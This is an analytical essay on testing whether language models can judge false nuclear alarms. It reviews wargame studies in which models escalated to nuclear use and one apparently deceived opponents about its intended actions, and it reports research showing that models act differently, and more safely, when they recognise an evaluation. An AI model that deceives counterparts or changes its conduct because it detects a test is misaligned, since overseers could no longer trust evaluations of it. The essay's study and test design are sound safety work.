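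The figures for individual models are lower because often only one side used nuclear weapons. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two. The percentages in the table mean that the models used nuclear weapons in 12, 9 and 11 appearances, or 32 out of 42 in all.

Some of this use may have been accidental. Payne counts two games in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, but he explains that both times it had chosen a lesser action, which an accident escalated. A few passages in the paper still describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices. An accident could also have turned a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once.

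### How well the models predicted each other

The models' predictions of their opponents' actions are the part of the study most like assessing a warning, because each one proved right or wrong on the same turn. Claude's predictions were the most accurate and had almost no overall bias. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated the severity of its opponents' actions by 43 points, and Gemini overestimated it by 55.

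Payne counts a prediction as exact if it falls within 50 points of the real action, which is generous. A final nuclear warning has a value of 950 and all-out nuclear war has a value of 1,000, so a model's prediction of a warning would count as exact even if its opponent launched an all-out nuclear war.

Some of the worst errors came just before the end of a game. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out attack. Soviet observers who assumed Able Archer was harmless because earlier exercises had been would have made a similar mistake if NATO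 had been planning to attack.

Payne describes Claude's deception as cunning. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at levels of escalation that involved nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls that explanation projection, the same kind of error as American analysts' mirror-imaging in 1984.

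His evidence that Claude deceived on purpose is weaker than he suggests. He treats as an admission Claude's statement that it is escalating above its "predicted opponent action". But Claude is comparing its action with its forecast of the opponent's action, as the instructions required, not with its own public announcement. GPT-5.2 may have been partly right.

### A warning that came true

One of Payne's scenarios resembles a false alarm. The models read in their briefing that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Both sides seem to have received this briefing, so each would have begun the game with a false warning about an opponent that had not yet done anything.

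Claude reacted most sceptically. Playing against Gemini, it noted that confidence in the intelligence was "moderate with significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It later escalated and won. In two games between Gemini and GPT-5.2, one side escalated to all-out nuclear war by the fourth or fifth turn. Gemini justified its attack by noting that GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while increasing its use of nuclear weapons, which was a real danger by then but one the two players had created.

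The scenario is nevertheless a poor test of whether a model can recognise a false warning. The models had no sensor data to check, and their instructions included a rule that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Because of that rule, a model could have attacked even if it had judged the intelligence doubtful.

### What did the deadlines change?

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against a rival and used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances. With a deadline, it used them in all eight and won six. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model restrained except when it is close to defeat, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

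The change in GPT-5.2's wins could be luck. If deadlines had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is much harder to attribute to chance, but the deadlines may not have caused it, because the stories also differed. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the deadline games included an imminent enemy strike and the overthrow of the government. The briefing for the overthrow scenario added that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. Such rounds would be better evidence that the deadlines mattered, but his list of the 21 games contains none.

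Even if deadlines did cause the change, they differ from the time pressure of a missile warning. A model that was behind on the last turn was certain to lose unless it acted. In September 1983, Moscow would have lost little by waiting ten minutes for radar data. Payne's result matters more for a government that intends to launch before the first warhead lands, because that government would also see waiting as a way to lose.

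### One model, three tests

GPT-5.2 also took part in two studies published in August 2026, with very different results.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations, along with 75 on other nuclear policies. In each crisis, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

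In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching always guaranteed victory. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most or all of their runs whatever the circumstances.

| Test | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of appearances |
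| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, one move in a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, one choice in a crisis scenario | Under 2% of answers |

These percentages measure slightly different things, because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Games with a deadline last 11 turns on average. In a game of that length, a player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn has about a 20% chance of using one at some point. This accounts for less than half of the gap. The rules of the test evidently affect the results so much that no single figure can describe how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

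Smaller changes, such as the language used, also affected launch rates. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when it was already winning, but never in Japanese. When the English prompts included an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

Jensen and colleagues found that a model often changed its answer when they asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States in the same scenarios. The researchers do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. An assessor could reasonably consider a country's doctrine when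 judging its intentions, but not when judging whether a satellite has detected a missile.

### Did the tests invite escalation?

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, and an all-out nuclear attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a model could destroy the enemy's capital and win. Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that no model ever made a concession, but the models may simply have been trying to win.

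Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial. His best defence is that the same rules led to very different play. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. The rules therefore did not force escalation, but Payne would need to run games that penalised escalation to find out how much his rules encouraged it.

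Payne also responds to the objection that the Cold War setting shaped the models' behavior. He argues that some historical grounding is useful and that each model kept its style of play whichever country it led. This is fairly convincing for the large differences between models, but less so for what they wrote about themselves. Payne presents Gemini's remarks about its "intuitive with bravado" style as self-awareness, although the phrase comes word for word from the profile of Beta's leader.

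The list of options can also make a model more likely to choose force. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of military decisions, acknowledges that it may have encouraged aggression by making half of its 30 options attacks. Jensen and colleagues' test did not offer the option of asking for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

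None of these decisions had real consequences. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons. The models may have been willing to launch only because nobody would die. Payne suggests that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but people also take risks in games that they would avoid in a war. Testing whether models are more reckless than people would require both to play the same game. Payne had no human players, and he overstates the findings of Lamparth and colleagues, who did. He describes the models in their wargame as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the original, as quoted by Touchent, says the models' responses "can be more aggressive".

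Payne admits that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, and both August studies included newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Stronger models have appeared since.

### What follows for 1979 and 1983

These experiments do not show whether a current model would have rejected the false attack at NORAD or the alarm at Serpukhov-15. No model in them had to compare a display with data from satellites that had detected nothing, or estimate how often a new warning system is wrong. A model's restraint would not show that it could recognize a false alarm either, since a program that always predicted the other side would hold back would miss a real attack.

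The unstable answers are a reason for caution, although they concern choices rather than judgements of fact. If a model's verdict on a warning varied as much, two officers with the same data might get opposite answers about whether the missiles were real. Asking several times would at least reveal the disagreement. Agreement would be weak evidence that the verdict was right, since runs of one model share the same training and could all make the same mistake.

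The predictions made by Payne's models are most relevant to Able Archer, where the difficulty was inferring an opponent's intentions from its behaviour. But the models were predicting other language models and were given every recent move and announcement, whereas American analysts in 1983 had to judge human leaders and did not know the state of many Soviet units.

In Payne's games, Claude predicted its opponents best but also used nuclear weapons in the most games, so a government could not assume that a model that assesses a crisis well will also give safe advice. This is some reason to keep an automated assessor separate from any program that recommends a response, as Hart and Goldwater wanted for NORAD and SAC.

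## How could these episodes be turned into a fair test?

Describing Petrov's alarm to a language model and asking whether the missiles were real would show almost nothing about its ability to assess the situation. The model would very probably answer no, but it could be recalling the story and its ending, which appear widely in the text that models learn from.

Forecasting researchers call testing on past events backtesting, and they call it leakage when knowledge of the outcome gets into the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that the question itself can leak the answer. If a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether anyone will find alien life before 2040 and asks us to predict it, the answer must be yes, because in 2035 he could not yet know that it was no. Asking today whether American missiles were about to hit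 the Soviet Union in September 1983 similarly gives the answer away, because if they had been, the examiner would probably not be here to ask.

### What memory does to the score

Telling the model to use only what people knew in 1983 doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on nine models and 470 forecasting questions and found that they didn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge date from after the cutoff date.

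Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort the result badly. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) assume that memory moves a forecast in a straight line from what the model would have predicted without it towards the true outcome. They measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model with no memory of the Petrov incident would put the chance of an attack at 60%. There was no attack, so its error would be 0.6 squared, or 0.36. A faint memory that moved the forecast halfway to the truth would lower it to 30% and cut the error to 0.09, a quarter of its original size.

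By their reasoning, leakage does the most damage when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. The Petrov alarm is close to the worst case, since sunlight caused a "highest reliability" warning. Their usual remedy is to compare the model with a similar one that has not learned the outcome, but for 1983 that second model would have to be trained only on text written before the alarm.

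### Too few cases, all with the same ending

The missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and September 1983 were all false, and Able Archer was only a NATO exercise. A program that always answers "false alarm" would therefore get a perfect score.

The historical record would show the same correct judgments even if the alarms had been very dangerous. Imagine 100 worlds that each went through three serious alarms, with a 20% chance of nuclear war each time. About 51 worlds would avoid war, and their historians would find that people had judged all three alarms correctly. In the other 49, the war might have left few historians to record the mistake.

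Three cases are also far too few. An assessor that fails 63% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing three independent trials (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), so three passes cannot rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, because an assessor that fails 1 time in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the assessor makes one error, it takes about 4,700 trials. An examiner would need that many harmless cases and as many attacks, since an assessor can be good at recognizing one and bad at recognizing the other.

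A government could keep an assessor from relying on its memory of past episodes by running it silently beside the real warning system. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does something similar with economic figures, collecting the models' estimates before the official release. But NORAD's system reported only 147 possible threats over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980. At that rate, collecting 3,000 cases would take about 31 years, and hopefully none would be an attack, so most of the test has to consist of invented cases.

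### Two alarms that few people know

Real incidents are still the best basis for invented ones, and leakage should be less of a problem with obscure incidents. Two of NORAD's threat assessment conferences are good candidates.

On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a missile that seemed about to land off the coast. Odom told Brzezinski that Mount Hebo was one of three radars on the west coast and that no second radar had confirmed the track. Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a higher-level conference called NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Brown. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because the track was unconfirmed and the predicted time of impact was passing.

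Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a decaying rocket body. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable", and that the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. He thought the cause might never become clear. The senators wrote a year later and may have had better information, but they don't explain what changed. An examiner can be sure there was no attack but much less sure why the radar reported one, so the test should give no marks for naming the rocket body.

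The alarm of March 1980 involved real missiles. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, SAC changed its readiness at 21:30 on 14 March, and at 21:32 NORAD and the Pentagon called the conference and the President's emergency command aircraft began to roll. The launches came from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual, but one missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later the officers had established that the impacts were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and the conference ended.

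Odom mentions two missiles, but Senators Hart and Goldwater count four, all of a submarine-launched type. They say that Soviet troops fired the missiles in training. Odom may have counted only the tracks that the conference discussed, but that is a guess. The senators also date the alarm to 15 March, perhaps because it was already the 15th in Greenwich.

"False alarm" would be a poor answer here, because the sensors correctly detected the launches. The test should have separate questions about whether missiles are in the air and whether they are part of an attack. Without cases like this one, an assessor could do well by reporting an attack whenever two kinds of sensor detect the same launch. In June 1980 Brown told President Carter that there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, apparently per year. The duty officers quickly dismissed most because of their direction, but a few lasted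 long enough or looked odd enough for SAC to take precautions.

### Building the cases

The examiner would start by establishing what people knew at each minute. For March 1980, the file for 21:32 would include the launches and the threat fan but not the impacts in Kamchatka. Where accounts conflict, as they do over the number of missiles or whether Petrov's crew had a clear picture, the examiner would write a version of the file for each account.

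Hindsight can influence the choice of facts even if every fact has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Someone who compiles a file on Petrov's alarm will be tempted to mention the angle of the sun. It would be safer to fill in the same form for every case, recording the state of each sensor, its recent reports, the weather and the position of the sun, whether or not they turned out to matter.

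The next step is to disguise the story, which takes more than changing the names. In a study of revenue forecasts, *CAME* (2026) replaced each company's name with "Entity X", but warns that the dates, currency and size of the revenue might still identify the company. Similarly, five missiles from one base, reported at night by a new satellite system, would identify Petrov's alarm even with the names changed. The examiner would have to change the number of missiles, the bases, the date and the type of sensor, and then work out the right answer again, because a report of seven missiles is different evidence from a report of 300. After each answer, the examiner could ask the model which historical event the case resembled, and separately analyse the cases it recognised.

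Jensen and colleagues show that carefully disguising real cases is practical. Their experts took situations from research on real crises, generalised them until they no longer described a particular case, and had other experts check the result. A test of warnings would have correct answers, though, unlike their questions about what a state should do.

Each harmless case then needs a twin in which the attack is real. The twins should differ only in evidence that would actually be different:

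| Model for the case | Harmless version | Matched attack | When the evidence separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | One radar reports a missile; a second radar with a clear view does not | Both radars report it | When the second radar reports |
| November 1979 | Display shows a mass attack; working satellites detect no launches | Same display; satellites detect the launches | Within about a minute with raw sensor data, never with the display alone |
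| March 1980 | Possible impact area includes Alaska; later tracking points to Kamchatka | Same first report; later tracking points to Alaska | After several minutes of tracking |
| September 1983 | Satellite reports a few missiles; radars later find nothing | Same report; radars later track the missiles | When the missiles should reach the radars' view |

An examiner could base the display in the November twin on the kind of test scenario that caused the alarm, since that scenario already looked like an all-out attack.

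An assessor that gives different answers for the twin cases before the evidence distinguishes them is guessing or reacting to something irrelevant. The examiner should expect the same probability for both at that stage, then check whether it moves in the right direction for each case once the evidence distinguishes them.

The wording of the test cases might contain irrelevant clues to the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on one set of invented forecasting questions by using shortcuts in the questions. The examiner should therefore first try the test on a simple program that only counts words. If the program can pick out the attacks, someone has to rewrite the cases.

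### Asking the questions

Each case should come in several versions: the processed display alone, the display with raw sensor data, the same data with the status of each sensor, and a version in which all the data passes through one computer. A good assessor should be less certain when it sees only the display. If its confidence stays the same, it is probably relying on the story of the episode rather than the data.

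For each version, the assessor would give a probability of attack, its reasons and a list of any further data it needed. The examiner would need to state how often attacks and false alarms occur in the imaginary world, because otherwise two assessors could reason equally well from different base rates and give very different answers. If the assessor requested a radar report, the examiner could supply it a few minutes later in the scenario. This would reward an assessor for identifying the evidence that would settle the question and judging whether there was time to wait for it.

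A model's stated reasons can reveal leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks the date of each. In this test, a claim about reflections from clouds would be suspicious if the file mentioned neither clouds nor the sun. But explanations can leave out what decided the answer, so it is better to change the facts and see whether the answer changes.

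Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used such a method to study decisions to start a war. He set five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, to either high or low, and gave 20 models all 32 combinations, ten times each. For a missile warning, the five facts could be whether the satellites detect launches, whether the radars detect missiles, whether these sensors are working, whether they share a computer, and whether there is a political crisis. When the sensors are working and independent, the first two facts should change the answer a lot, and an assessor whose answer changes more with the crisis has a serious fault.

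The examiner would also reword and repeat each case, because Jensen and colleagues found that models often change their answers. Repetition measures how stable an answer is, but it doesn't add independent trials. A test of warnings should follow Jensen and colleagues in treating the scenario, not the single response, as the unit of analysis, so ten runs of 300 cases would count as 300 trials.

### Models that recognise a test

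A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Chupilkin repeated his whole experiment with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The models' average willingness to start a war fell from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 0 to 100, and it fell for all 20 models. The probability of success was the most influential factor for 17 models without the added sentence but for only eight with it, while civilian victims were the most influential factor for the other 12.

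Chupilkin is careful not to call this deception, and his sentence was unusually blunt. Deciding whether to go to war also differs from judging a warning. But a model that recognised a test about nuclear alarms might well call the alarm false because people praise Petrov for that answer, and the examiner would mistake this for good judgement.

What a model writes does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's models after a task whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Without being asked, however, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore treats such unprompted remarks as a lower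 bound on how often models recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers studied six models and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by each model's internal activity, though not perfectly.

The examiner could make the test less obvious by hiding the important cases among routine work. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, about 25 for every one on a possible threat. A model that had just processed 25 sensor adjustments would have less reason to suspect a test than one that received a nuclear crisis as its first message. The examiner could also tell the model in only some cases that it is being tested, and report how the results differ.

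### Scoring two kinds of error

Accuracy alone is a bad way to choose between assessors. Suppose that two of them judge 100 harmless cases and 100 attacks. All the numbers here are invented, including the units of harm:

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases called attacks | 18 | 2 |
| Attacks called harmless | 2 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Harm if "attack" means starting bomber engines (1 per false alarm, 50 per missed attack) | 118 | 902 |
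| Harm if "attack" means launching missiles (1,000 per false alarm, 50 per missed attack) | 18,100 | 2,900 |

Assessor A is much better for deciding whether to start engines, because crews can shut them down again and a false alarm does little harm. Assessor B is much better if a launch follows automatically from the verdict, because nobody can recall a missile. The last two rows differ only in how much harm a false alarm does.

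The ranking also depends on how many cases are attacks. Half the cases in this test are attacks, but if only one alarm in 1,000 were real in service, then over 100,000 alarms assessor A would cause 18,082 units of harm by starting engines and assessor B only 2,898. B would then be the better choice even for the reversible response. An examiner should therefore report the two error rates separately and let the government apply its own harm values and base rate.

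A probability is more useful than a verdict because the same assessor can inform both the decision to start engines and the decision to launch. With the values in the table, starting engines is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about 2%, while launching would require more than 95%.

Scoring the probabilities also needs care. Suppose an attack is real, and one assessor had put its chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier errors are similar, at 0.81 and 0.998, although the second assessor gave the attack a hundredth of the probability that the first did. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, with penalties of 2.3 and 6.9. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration, which measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

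### What a good test would leave open

People would have to invent all the attacks in the test, so an assessor could recognise every one and still miss an attack unlike any of them. The same applies to false alarms. A test written in August 1983 would probably not have included sunlight reflecting off clouds, and 3,000 correct answers on other faults would have been little evidence that an assessor could handle that one.

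Able Archer would be only partly usable, because historians still disagree about what Soviet commanders feared.

A test of the assessor alone would also not show what officers would do with its answers, which only exercises with serving officers could.

Even a good result would not stay valid for long. Chupilkin notes that companies can change the model behind a name without notice, so the result would apply only to the exact version tested. If the cases became public, later models could be trained on them, and an enemy could study which kinds of attack the assessor tended to miss.
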